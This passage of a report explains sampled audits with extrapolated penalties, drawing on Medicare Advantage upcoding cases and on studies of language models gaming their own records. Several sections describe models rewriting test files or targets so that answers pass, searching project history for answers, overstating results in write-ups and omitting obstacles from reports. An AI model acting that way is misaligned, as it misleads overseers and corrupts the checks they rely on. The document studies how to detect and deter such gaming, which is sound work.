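# Sampled audits with extrapolated penalties as a check on systems that shape their own records

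## How records come to be gamed, and what a sampled audit does about it

A sampled audit is a close review of a small random selection from a much larger body of records. Auditors use it where checking every record thoroughly would cost too much. Some also use *extrapolation*, which means estimating the errors in the unreviewed records from those in the sample, and charging for them. Extrapolation matters most where the party under review also writes the evidence about itself. The *record* is whatever a judge sees in place of the work, such as a medical chart, a log, a test result, or a language model's report of what it did. The *audited party* is the person, firm or model whose records an auditor checks.

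In March 2026 the American health insurer Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million over records of this kind. Medicare, the federal health programme for older and disabled people, pays private insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses. According to the Justice Department's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, Aetna paid coders to reread patients' charts for the 2015 payment year and list every condition the charts supported. Aetna submitted the conditions it had not previously reported and collected more money. When the coders found no support for a diagnosis that Aetna had already reported, Aetna allegedly left it in place, because withdrawing it would have meant repaying Medicare. The settlement included no finding of liability.

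A coding model can be in a similar position. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine some numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and a blank for the answer, and another with code that tests the answer. It can edit both files, and training rewards it whenever the test passes. So the model can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that every answer passes.

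### Between lying and honest error

Some gaming is lying. Parduhn (2026), in *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*, reported the Justice Department's allegation that a Florida medical group made up diagnosis codes from 2020 to 2024. An auditor who checks an invented code against the patient's chart should find no support for it. Honest errors follow a different pattern. A clerk who misreads charts will sometimes report too much and sometimes too little, so over thousands of charts the mistakes partly cancel.

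Optimization against a record need not involve either. The audited party can choose, from the entries it could defend, only those that benefit it. Aetna allegedly used chart reviews to add diagnoses but not to remove unsupported ones. Even if each added diagnosis had good support, as may have been the case, this one-sided use of the reviews would still skew the record. The government's case rested on the unsupported codes that stayed in. A coding model that reports nineteen passing tests and omits the twentieth, which failed, also skews its record through selection, without writing a false sentence.

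Records can also be gamed by adding detail. In the case behind the Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then urged doctors to add them to the notes of past visits, often months and sometimes more than a year later. Kaiser also allegedly tied bonuses to diagnosis goals. A patient might well have had the condition, but Medicare also requires that the record of a face-to-face visit support the diagnosis and, for an outpatient visit, that the condition required or affected care. The government said many of the additions had nothing to do with the visit. This case also ended in a settlement with no finding of liability.

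Misleading emphasis is harder to detect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes a medical conversation setting that partly rewards a model for sycophancy, or pleasing the user. A model could do this by dwelling on the reassuring part of the evidence, and a reviewer checking the answer line by line might find no errors.

The tampering in Countdown-Code is much cruder. Rewriting a test so that it always passes is closer to forging a record than to choosing what to emphasise in it. Khalifa and colleagues chose the puzzle partly because a program can establish the right answer exactly and with little computation. Results from such settings are therefore better evidence about gaming that a strong reviewer can recognise than about gaming that can be defended.

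### Training on a score

Language models first learn to predict text. In a later stage of training, called *reinforcement learning*, the model repeatedly attempts tasks, a program gives each attempt a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write sixteen answers to each programming problem. An answer that passed the tests earned 3.5 points, and a well-formed answer that failed earned 0.5. If one answer passes and the other fifteen are well-formed failures, the group's average is about 0.69, so the passing answer is 2.81 points above average and each failure is 0.19 below. The algorithm pushes the model towards answers above the average and away from those below it, in proportion to their distance from the average. The push towards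 the passing answer is just as strong if that answer passed by tampering with the test.

*Reward hacking* is earning a high score by exploiting the way a program computes it, without doing what the score's designers wanted to measure. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that training does not remove reward hacking because the reward captures only part of the goal, so training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, whether that is a hack or a real solution. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which is older than language models and holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

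Models vary a good deal in how readily they learn to hack. When Khalifa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train eight off-the-shelf models on their puzzle, only two learned to hack. They then took models that hadn't and first trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, roughly 1.2 percent of which contained hacks. The same reinforcement learning then left one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, hacking in more than 96 percent of cases. Gui gave recent coding models twenty hard tasks from large software projects, in a sealed environment with the answers removed. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, for instance by searching the project's history for the later fix. This shows that models now in use still try to cheat, but not how often they cheat on everyday work, because Gui counted attempts and picked tasks hard enough to provoke them.

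Catching a hack takes two checks. The *weak check* is a cheap test run on every record. The *strong check* is more reliable but slower or more expensive, so an auditor can run it only on a sample. A *hack* is one output that passes the weak check without doing the task; in the experiments of Li and colleagues, it is one that passes the weak check and fails the strong one. For the arithmetic puzzle, the weak check runs the test file that the model hands back. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the original test file as the strong check and measures reward hacking by the gap between the two scores. In *EvilGenie* (2025), the strong check relies partly on secrecy. Coding agents can read and edit the test files in their working directory, but they aren't told that the benchmark holds back a random 30 percent of the test cases, up to ten.

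Watching the weak check more closely is no substitute for audits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracked a small simulated learner whose rate of accepted answers kept climbing while its rate of correct answers eventually fell. The paper explains that the information available in training could not separate correct answers from wrong answers that had been accepted, and that audits supplied the missing information.

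### How Medicare Advantage pays

Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals a fixed rate for each service. In Medicare Advantage, which had 34.9 million members in 2025, the government instead pays a private insurer a fixed rate for each member, and the insurer covers the care. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, sets out the formula:

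payment = base rate × risk score

The base rate depends on the insurer's bid and a benchmark for the county. The risk score is the member's expected cost relative to the national average in traditional Medicare. The Medicare agency calculates it from age, sex and similar facts, and from the member's diagnoses, which it sorts into groups of related conditions with similar costs. Some conditions have several grades of severity. Chronic kidney disease, for example, has four, and a patient whose codes fall into two of them counts only at the more severe one. Diagnoses from one year set the next year's payment. If the base rate is $10,000 a year, a diagnosis that raises a member's score from 1.0 to 1.2 brings the insurer another $2,000.

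Paying this way makes sense because a flat rate would encourage insurers to avoid sick people. But it also rewards *upcoding*, which is recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than the patient's condition warrants. MedPAC projected that risk scores in 2026 would run about 10 percent above those of similar people in traditional Medicare, or about 4 percent after a legally required reduction. It put the cost of the remaining gap at $22 billion, out of $615 billion in payments. Part of the gap comes from insurers documenting real illness more fully and part from fraud, and MedPAC says the available data often cannot separate the causes.

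The size of the gap is disputed. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the insurers' lobby group Better Medicare Alliance, cited an analysis by leaders of the Medicare agency that found a difference of only 1.5 to 2 percent. *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event* (Parduhn, 2026) reported that the commission's chair defended its estimates to the same group in September. Whichever estimate is right, a difference between averages cannot show which diagnoses lack support, so someone has to review the charts to find them.

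Medicare does this through *Risk Adjustment Data Validation*, or RADV. A computer can confirm that a diagnosis came from a hospital stay or a face-to-face visit, which can serve as the weak check. For the strong check, a person reads the medical record to see whether it supports the diagnosis. This is weaker than checking a sum because the chart is also a record, and if the government's account of Kaiser is right, the audited party can shape the chart as well as the diagnosis code.

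### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an insurer reports 10,000 diagnoses of one kind in a year, each worth $2,000. Those 10,000 are the *population*, the records the audit will draw a conclusion about. The auditor has money to review 100 and picks them at random. Each diagnosis is a *sampling unit*, and its chance of review, here 1 percent, is the *audit rate*. Reviewers read the chart behind each of the 100 and find no support for 12 of the diagnoses.

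The auditor therefore estimates that 12 percent of the population lacks support, which is 1,200 diagnoses worth $2.4 million. Another sample would have given a somewhat different count. With only 100 charts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 18 percent, which is a reason for auditors to base the charge on a deliberately low estimate. The insurer returns $24,000 if the auditor charges only for the errors the reviewers found, but $2.4 million if the auditor extrapolates from the 12 percent estimate. In Medicare Advantage, insurers and the government have fought over that difference for more than a decade.

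Finally, the insurer decides how to code next year. Suppose it considers adding one unsupported diagnosis worth $2,000. Without extrapolation, it has a 1 percent chance of repaying the $2,000, so the expected cost is only $20 and adding the diagnosis is profitable. With extrapolation, each error in the sample counts as a hundred in the population. The insurer now has a 1 percent chance of owing another $200,000, which is an expected cost of $2,000. That just cancels the gain, and only if an audit is certain, the reviewers miss nothing and the auditor charges the middle estimate. If the insurer expects an audit one year in ten, the expected cost falls to $200 and it still expects to gain $1,800.

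Real audits involve larger sums. In *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, Parduhn (2026) reported that the health department's inspector general had put overpayments to one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan at almost $180 million over two years.

The same cycle can occur when training a model. The population is a batch of outputs, the strong check covers some of those that passed the weak one, and a caught hack receives a lower reward. But while an insurer can read about a penalty and change its coding before any auditor arrives, the training algorithm adjusts the model only on rewards it has computed, so a penalty has no effect unless it is applied to an output.

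### Measuring, recovering, deterring

An audit can measure how common gaming is, recover what the audited party gained from it, or deter the next offence. The arithmetic above suggests that one design does not do all three at once. Charging an audited insurer the middle estimate recovers the right amount on average, but it deters poorly if audits are rare.

An audit sample chosen to recover money can also be a poor measure of the overall error rate. The inspector general has audited high-risk diagnoses at 30 or more Medicare Advantage contracts and found, according to MedPAC, that medical records did not support 70 percent of the codes. For acute strokes that appeared on one physician's record but no hospital record, the error rate was 96 percent. The inspector general concluded that these patients generally had a history of stroke, which does not add to the risk score. Auditors trying to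 recover money should look at such diagnoses, but the 70 percent rate applies only to the diagnoses they singled out as suspicious, not to Medicare Advantage as a whole. A plain random sample would give a fair overall rate, but most of the audit budget would go to charts with no errors.

Similarly, in training, Li and colleagues nearly eliminated hacking with audits aimed at chosen groups of outputs, while random audits with the same penalty and budget rule did not. An audit design that is good for estimating a rate may therefore be poor for changing behaviour. It remains an open question whether strict checks on a random sample, with penalties scaled up to cover everything unchecked, can both detect and deter gaming when the audited party writes the record and has a strong incentive to learn how the audit works.

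## Deciding what counts as a violation and what evidence can show it

Before counting bad records, an auditor has to decide what makes a record bad. Suppose an insurer reports that a member has heart failure. The auditor can ask three things:

1. *Support*: does the medical record back the claim?
2. *Truth*: is the medical record right, so that the member really has heart failure?
3. *Shaping*: even if the record is true, did someone arrange it to score well?

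A claim can be supported but false, as when a nurse writes down a disease that the patient doesn't have. It can also be true but unsupported, as when a patient takes insulin every day but no doctor mentions diabetes in that year's notes. And a claim can be both true and supported even if the insurer sent someone to look for the condition and nobody then treated it.

An auditor can judge support from the notes alone. Judging truth requires outside evidence, such as a laboratory result. Shaping is the hardest to establish because the auditor needs to know what the audited party looked for and what it left out.

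### What a Medicare audit checks

RADV mainly tests whether medical records support diagnoses. CMS's *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, states that the audits confirm "the presence of diagnoses" in valid records that the insurer submits. CMS sends the insurer a list of sampled members and the groups of conditions to check. The insurer chooses which records to send. It must send at least one valid record for each group and may send up to twice as many records as groups. A valid record comes from a face-to-face visit in the right year and has a suitable clinician's legible signature. If CMS rejects a record as invalid, the insurer can replace it until the deadline.

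Certified coders read the medical records, according to CMS (2025). They don't examine patients. The CDC's official coding guidelines (2026) use "provider" for the clinician legally accountable for establishing the diagnosis, and the coder turns that clinician's words into codes. CMS's *Contract-Level RADV Medical Record Reviewer Guidance* (2020) tells coders to check that a listed condition is consistent with the rest of the record, including the patient's history and medications. But a prescription alone doesn't count as proof, even if doctors use the drug for only one disease.

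Checking whether records support what was reported can still catch a great deal. For its *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes*, the HHS inspector general (HHS OIG) sampled high-risk diagnoses at a Pennsylvania insurer that Aetna administers. The records did not support the diagnoses in 222 of the 269 yearly member files sampled.

The test is much weaker when the insurer arranges the visit that produces the record. A *health risk assessment* is a review of a person's health, risks and daily activities. It is often part of a yearly check-up, but insurers also send clinicians to members' homes to do one. CMS accepts the assessment as a record in its own right if an eligible clinician completed it face to face. A nurse practitioner working for the insurer's contractor can therefore record a diagnosis during a home visit, and the insurer can use that one note both to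 claim the payment and to defend it in an audit.

### Diagnoses that appear nowhere else

The inspector general tried to measure how much money depends on such notes. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage* (2024) covers diagnoses from 2022 that appeared only on a health risk assessment or on a chart review linked to one. Chart reviews are rereadings of members' records, like the ones Aetna paid for. The data showed no other visit, test, procedure or supply for these diagnoses, which brought insurers an estimated $7.5 billion in 2023 for 1.7 million members. The inspector general concluded that either the diagnoses were wrong or people with serious conditions had gone without care.

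Home visits made up 13 percent of the assessments and linked chart reviews but 46 percent of the payments. The average home assessment brought the insurer $1,869, compared with $365 for one in a clinic, even though visiting clinicians usually have less diagnostic equipment. About 14,000 members had a single home assessment and no other record of care that year, and insurers collected $60.6 million for them.

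One company received about two-thirds of the payments tied to home assessments and linked chart reviews, although it had 28 percent of the members. KFF Health News' *Watchdog Calls for Tighter Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Home Visits* identified the company as UnitedHealthcare.

These figures are good evidence of a pattern, but they don't show how many of the diagnoses were false. The inspector general did not review the medical records. CMS does not require insurers to flag these assessments, so the inspector general had to infer which visits included one. The data also left out care covered by other payers, such as the Veterans Health Administration, so some patients may have received treatment that the data didn't show.

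CMS pointed to the unopened medical records when it declined to restrict payment for home-visit diagnoses. *Flawed OIG Report Paints Misleading Picture of HRAs in Medicare Advantage*, from the insurers' trade association AHIP, made a similar defence, stressing that every diagnosis needs documentation from a face-to-face visit and is open to a RADV audit. This defence addresses whether records support the diagnoses, but the inspector general was asking whether the diagnoses were true and whether anyone had acted on them. In 2026 the web page for HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage* still listed all three of its recommendations as unimplemented, including one to audit these diagnoses specifically.

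In July 2026 UnitedHealth released a review it had commissioned from FTI Consulting of 200 randomly chosen home visits from the year before. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Risk Assessment Report and Context*, the records supported 96.6 percent of 494 diagnoses, all but 17. But FTI's first pass used only the records of the home visits. In Kelly's *UHC’s HouseCalls Report Shows Medical Record Support but Ignores Central Question*, a company spokesperson said that FTI, like CMS in its RADV audits, did no clinical review. Paul Jacobs, a health economist at Johns Hopkins, told Kelly that "accuracy isn't the point", because Medicare pays billions for codes that often don't lead to care.

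FTI then rechecked the 17 failures against other medical records and paid claims, and confirmed 12 of them. UnitedHealth reports no similar recheck of the 477 diagnoses that passed, though a search of the claims could have shown how many of those patients received any treatment. The company did not tell Healthcare Dive how much money the 3.4 percent error rate would represent across its whole business.

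One of the inspector general's proposals would have CMS pay for a home-visit diagnosis only if the medical record showed that the insurer had taken meaningful steps to connect the patient with care. This would expand what an ordinary record review can check, because a coder could look for evidence of those steps, but it would also give insurers a reason to generate that evidence.

### Note-taking software and coding intensity

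*AI scribes*, software that listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note, now write part of the medical record too. Some also suggest billing codes. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026. Insurers worry that these tools raise *coding intensity*, meaning that doctors record more conditions, or more complex visits, for similar patients.

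The clearest figures come from the University of California, San Francisco, where doctors who adopted a scribe billed 5.8 percent more units of work a week than those who didn't and saw 2.8 percent more patients. Roughly half the increase therefore came from extra visits, and the rest from about 3 percent more billed work per visit. Insurers denied the two groups' claims at the same rate, which suggests that the new notes supported the codes. But according to Digital Health Insights, the researchers could not tell whether the extra units reflected more care, more accurate coding or overstatement, and they called for randomized studies. The same article reported that clinicians using a scribe at Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14 percent more risk-adjustment diagnoses per visit.

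Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* covers six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. HLTH (2026) reported that the share of new-patient visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points across the six between 2018 and 2024. This is weak evidence that scribes caused the rise, because Trilliant had already found that coding intensity rose in every outpatient setting from 2018 to 2023. In emergency departments, the share of visits at one of the higher levels rose from 32.5 to 39.6 percent.

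Trilliant also offers the innocent explanation that doctors used to under-code because their notes were incomplete or because they feared being accused of fraud. If so, a scribe that recorded visits accurately would also push codes up. The direction of the change alone can't show whether the higher codes are justified, but a reviewer with a recording of the visit could compare it with the note.

People in the industry disagree about how much is known. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls the claims against these tools "unsubstantiated" and mentions other causes, such as an ageing population. Advisory Board (2026) quotes Caroline Pearson, director of a health-technology institute, as saying that investors, insurers and providers all agree in private that scribes raise coding intensity. Both could be right, since doctors who adopt scribes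 do seem to bill more per visit, but nobody has yet shown that the additional codes are wrong.

### Applying the questions to a model's report

A coding model that reports "all tests pass" makes a claim much like an insurer's. An auditor can check whether the record supports the claim by looking for the passing tests in the model's log, and whether the claim is true by rerunning the original tests. Running an experiment ten times and reporting only the best result would be one way to shape the record.

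Models do overstate their results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. Epoch could judge the write-ups because it had a measured result to compare them with, which someone reading only the write-ups would have lacked.

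Omissions are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. Such an omission is a violation only if the rules require the model to disclose what went wrong.

OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which is a reason to include a duty to disclose in the task instructions. If the instructions require a report to name every step the model could not complete, an auditor can compare the report with the log and count each missing step as a violation. Without such a rule, the auditor has to argue about what the report should have emphasized. But a disclosure rule works only for omissions that someone anticipated, and it does not cover a report that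 describes the model's successes at length and mentions the missing file only in the last line.

### Evidence that the audited party did not write

In all these cases, checking whether a record is true requires evidence that the audited party did not produce. Auditors of models and of insurers can use several kinds.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Whether code works on cases the model never saw | They cover only the cases that someone thought to include |
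| Re-execution | Whether a reported result comes back when the auditor runs the same code | It can cost as much as the original run, and honest results can vary between runs |
| System-level logs | Which commands the model ran and which files it changed | They don't show whether the answer is right, and the model must not be able to edit them |
| Third-party records | Whether another doctor or a laboratory dealt with the condition, or whether a cited article contains the claimed finding | Gaps are common, so a missing record proves little |

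Hidden tests and re-execution are useful for code, where a program can check whether an answer is right. System-level logs are better for showing how the model got its answer. If a model rewrites a test file and then reports that the tests passed, a log of file changes shows the edit even if the model's answer is correct.

None of this is enough for open-ended work, where nobody can write a test in advance. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which researchers gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished paper and had the paper's authors grade the result. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. This kind of check draws on knowledge the agent did not supply, but it is expensive and depends on finding people who have already done the work.

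Medicare has many third-party records because hospitals, laboratories and pharmacies all bill for their services. An auditor could use them to find home-visit diagnoses with no sign of treatment, as the inspector general did. But the auditor should investigate further before counting such a diagnosis as a violation, because a stable condition may need no new test or supply in a given year.

### When the reviewer is wrong

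Reviewers also make mistakes, and even good ones disagree. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared the diagnosis codes that two teams assigned to the same 110 patient visits. The teams shared only 73 percent of the codes that either one used. After clinical coders removed the codes that no one could defend, agreement rose only to 77 percent. Most of the gap came from differences in what each team thought worth coding. Agreement was lower in *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025), where an expert chose the same billing code as professional coders for only 52 of 117 visits.

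Those coders had to choose codes from scratch. RADV coders have the easier task of deciding whether a record supports a particular condition, so they probably agree more often. But even rare mistakes can badly distort an audit when violations are also rare.

Two numbers describe a reviewer's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of real violations that the reviewer flags. *Specificity* is the share of sound records that the reviewer passes. Together with the true rate of violations, they determine the rate that the audit will observe on average:

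observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 2 percent of records contain a violation, and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. Out of 10,000 records, 200 contain violations and the reviewer flags 180 of them. The reviewer also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,800 sound records, or 490. That makes 670 flags, 73 percent of them false alarms, and an observed violation rate of 6.7 percent. If each record is worth $2,000, an auditor who trusted the flags would charge $1.34 million for violations worth $400,000.

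An auditor who knows the reviewer's accuracy can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85, or 2 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

When violations are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the auditor assumes a specificity of 96 percent when it is really 95, the estimate rises from 2 percent to 3.1 percent. Assuming 94 percent lowers it to 0.8 percent, and assuming 93 percent makes it negative, which is impossible. An error in the assumed sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 80 percent instead of 90 raises the estimate only to 2.3 percent.

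Small samples add noise to the estimate. If the auditor reviews 100 records with this reviewer, seven flags give an estimate of 2.4 percent, ten give 5.9 percent and four give minus 1.2 percent. Reviewing more records reduces this noise but does not correct a wrong figure for specificity. To measure specificity, the auditor can give the reviewer records already known to be sound and count the false alarms. Measuring a specificity of 95 percent to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 such records.

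Checking the flags again is often cheaper, and RADV does this. If the first coder finds that a record does not support a condition, a second coder reads it, and a third reads it if the first two disagree. Suppose each coder has the accuracy in the example, they make mistakes independently, and the third coder's view is final. Then the false alarms fall from 490 to about 48, while the number of real violations caught drops only from 180 to 178. The observed rate is now about 2.3 percent, close to the truth. But independence is a generous assumption, because coders with the same training and guidelines will tend to make the same mistakes, which a second reading will miss.

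RADV's procedure also favours the insurer, because only a record that fails the first reading gets a second. This protects insurers from false charges, which matters if CMS multiplies each error across thousands of members. But CMS can't learn from the second readings how many unsupported diagnoses the first coder let through. An auditor who wants to measure sensitivity has to recheck some of the records that passed as well, or plant known violations among the records. Planted violations may overstate sensitivity, because real ones may come from someone who was trying to get past the reviewer.

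Sensitivity also depends on the kind of violation the auditor is looking for. A coder may be very good at spotting a diagnosis with no support but have almost no chance of spotting a false one in a clear, signed note from a home visit. Suppose the coder flags 5 percent of false diagnoses and 5 percent of true ones. The denominator of the correction formula is then zero, and the coder will flag about 5 percent of the diagnoses whether none or all of them are false.

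## Drawing the sample and keeping the draw unpredictable

Reviewers can judge only the records that the auditor draws. Before drawing any, the auditor has to define the population being audited, list it, decide what counts as one item and choose how many items to read.

### The list and the sampling unit

CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023) gives sampling rules to the contractors who review claims in traditional Medicare. The population, which it calls the *universe*, is all the claims potentially under review. From the universe, the contractor builds a *sampling frame*, a list of every unit the draw could select. The contractor may leave out claims that were already reviewed, paid nothing or have missing information, and the final estimate covers only the units in the frame.

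Who makes the list also matters. Medicare pays the claims, so its contractors can build the list from its own payment data, and a doctor can't leave off an awkward claim. An auditor of a coding model needs something similar, such as a log that records every run and that the model cannot edit. A list of completed tasks would omit the runs that the model abandoned, and no sample from that list would show what happened in them.

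The sampling unit can be one line of a claim, a whole claim, or everything billed for one patient or one day. The choice changes what an error rate means. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the safety results that Anthropic published for Claude 2, one of its early models. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model had given a response worse than a standard refusal on four prompts, or 1.2 percent. Users receive individual responses, and the share of those that were bad could be as low as 0.24 percent, if one of the five went wrong each time, or as high as 1.2 percent, if all five did.

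Reports of zero are just as hard to compare. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) collects examples from AI developers in which OpenAI counted repeated attempts at one task, Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted tasks with 5 to 30 attempts at each. These counts can't be used directly in the formulas below, which assume independent draws.

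### Finding at least one violation

Suppose a share *p* of the records contain a violation. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An auditor who draws n records at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation when (1 − p)^n, the chance of finding none, is 0.05. Here p is the violation rate, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Rounded up, the auditor needs 299 records at a violation rate of 1 percent and 2,995 at 0.1 percent.

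| Records reviewed | Chance of a hit at a 1% rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 299 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 2,995 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

The 100 charts in the earlier insurer example are plenty for finding a problem that affects 12 percent of diagnoses, but they have more than a one-in-three chance of missing one that affects 1 percent. The size of the population hardly matters. If the list has only 10,000 records and the auditor never draws the same one twice, 294 are enough instead of 299. The reviewer's accuracy matters more. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of violations, a 1 percent rate is effectively 0.9 percent, and the auditor needs 332 records.

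If the sample is clean, the auditor can use the same formula to calculate how high the true rate might still be. Any rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) would have produced at least one hit more than 95 percent of the time. Since ln 0.05 is nearly −3, that limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressing surgeons who claimed complication rates of zero. After a hundred clean charts, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, which in the insurer's population means 300 diagnoses worth $600,000.

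Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts that developers use to test whether models refuse. A run with no failures puts the failure rate below 0.57 percent. Such a run is real evidence for a rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent, because it is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. It is very weak evidence for 0.05 percent over 0.1 percent, because it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. A model that fails 0.1 percent of the time would pass all 520 prompts in 59 percent of such tests.

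These limits hold only if the auditor fixes the sample size before seeing any results, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) specifies for its own audit. An auditor who keeps drawing until 299 records in a row are clean will eventually succeed, even if the true rate is well above 1 percent.

Running many audits also raises the number of records each one needs. If an auditor wants to be 95 percent confident in ten clean results at once, *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides the 5 percent allowance for error among them, so each result must meet a 99.5 percent standard. At a violation rate of 1 percent, each audit then needs 528 records.

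Showing that a rate has changed takes far more trials. Kaur calculates that to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, an auditor needs about 3,679 trials before the change and the same number after it.

### Estimating the rate

An auditor who wants to know how common violations are, and not just whether there are any, starts from the margin of error *e* that the audit can tolerate. For 95 percent confidence:

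n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

The formula requires a guess at the error rate the audit is meant to estimate, which can come from a small pilot sample. In the insurer example, 12 errors in 100 charts gave a margin of about 6 percentage points either way. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes 1,015 charts, or about 920 after adjusting for a population of only 10,000. Because the formula squares the margin, halving it takes four times as many records.

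An auditor who has no estimate of the error rate can assume 50 percent, which requires the largest sample. For a margin of 5 points and a population of 20,000, the formula then gives a sample of 377. *Extrapolating Error Rate from Statistical Sampling To Larger Populations* (Iowa Department of Health and Human Services, 2023) has a worked example with almost the same sample size, 372 claims out of 20,000. Fifteen of the sampled claims contain an error, which is 4 percent of the claims but 15 percent of the money.

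That gap matters because the formula above applies to shares of records. The estimate of money in Iowa's example depends on 15 claims that are much larger than average. If those payments were all the same size and entirely improper, the margin on the 15 percent would be between six and seven points, wider than the five the sample was supposed to guarantee. Auditors who plan to charge for errors should therefore base the sample size on the spread of dollar amounts.

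CMS refuses to set a minimum sample size because, it says, no single number suits every case. It tells contractors to consider their resources too, and argues that a small random sample is still valid, only less precise. CMS is right that a small random sample doesn't bias the estimate, but a provider whose bill is based on 30 claims has good reason to care about precision.

### Strata and weights

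An auditor who already knows something about the records can learn more on the same budget by dividing the population into groups, or *strata*, and sampling each one separately. Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's 10,000 diagnoses are of a suspicious kind and 75 percent of them lack support, while only 5 percent of the other 9,000 do. The suspicious group then has 750 errors and the rest have 450, for a total of 1,200, the same 12 percent as before.

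The most precise way to divide the sample is in proportion to each stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no finding is √(p(1 − p)):

stratum's share of the sample = (size × standard deviation) ÷ (sum of the same product over all strata)

Here the products are 433 for the suspicious diagnoses and 1,961 for the rest, so a sample of 100 should contain 18 suspicious diagnoses and 82 others. Stratifying this way reduces the margin of error from 6.4 points to 4.7. Without strata, the auditor would have to read about 184 charts to reach the same margin. Matching the sample to the population, with 10 suspicious diagnoses and 90 others, achieves nearly all of the reduction, with a margin of 4.9 points. A bad guess about the error rates makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

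Suppose the auditor also wants to recover money and takes 50 diagnoses from each stratum. The reviewers find 38 errors among the suspicious diagnoses and 2 among the rest. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 40 percent, which would mean 4,000 bad diagnoses and a bill of $8 million. That estimate is far too high because each suspicious diagnosis had a 1 in 20 chance of selection and each ordinary one only 1 in 180.

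*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by dividing each finding by its chance of selection:

estimated total = sum of (finding ÷ probability of selection)

Each suspicious error counts as 20 and each ordinary error as 180. The estimate is 38 × 20 + 2 × 180 = 1,120 bad diagnoses, close to the true 1,200. But if the reviewers had found one more ordinary error, the estimate would have risen by 180 diagnoses and $360,000. Sampling a big stratum thinly gives each error in it a large weight, which makes the estimate unstable.

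Real audits also seem to give claims unequal chances of selection. In one case from the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *What Providers Need to Know About Statistical Sampling & Extrapolation*, a provider had 1,757 claims averaging $922. The 64 claims in the sample averaged $4,478, so the state probably drew large claims more often. Reviewers found that 64 percent of the money in the sample was an overpayment. Applying that share to everything the provider received would give about $1.03 million, but the state's estimate was $838,370. The leaflet attributes the difference to "statistical adjustments" but doesn't give the weights, which the provider would need to check the figure.

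### Outputs that come in clusters

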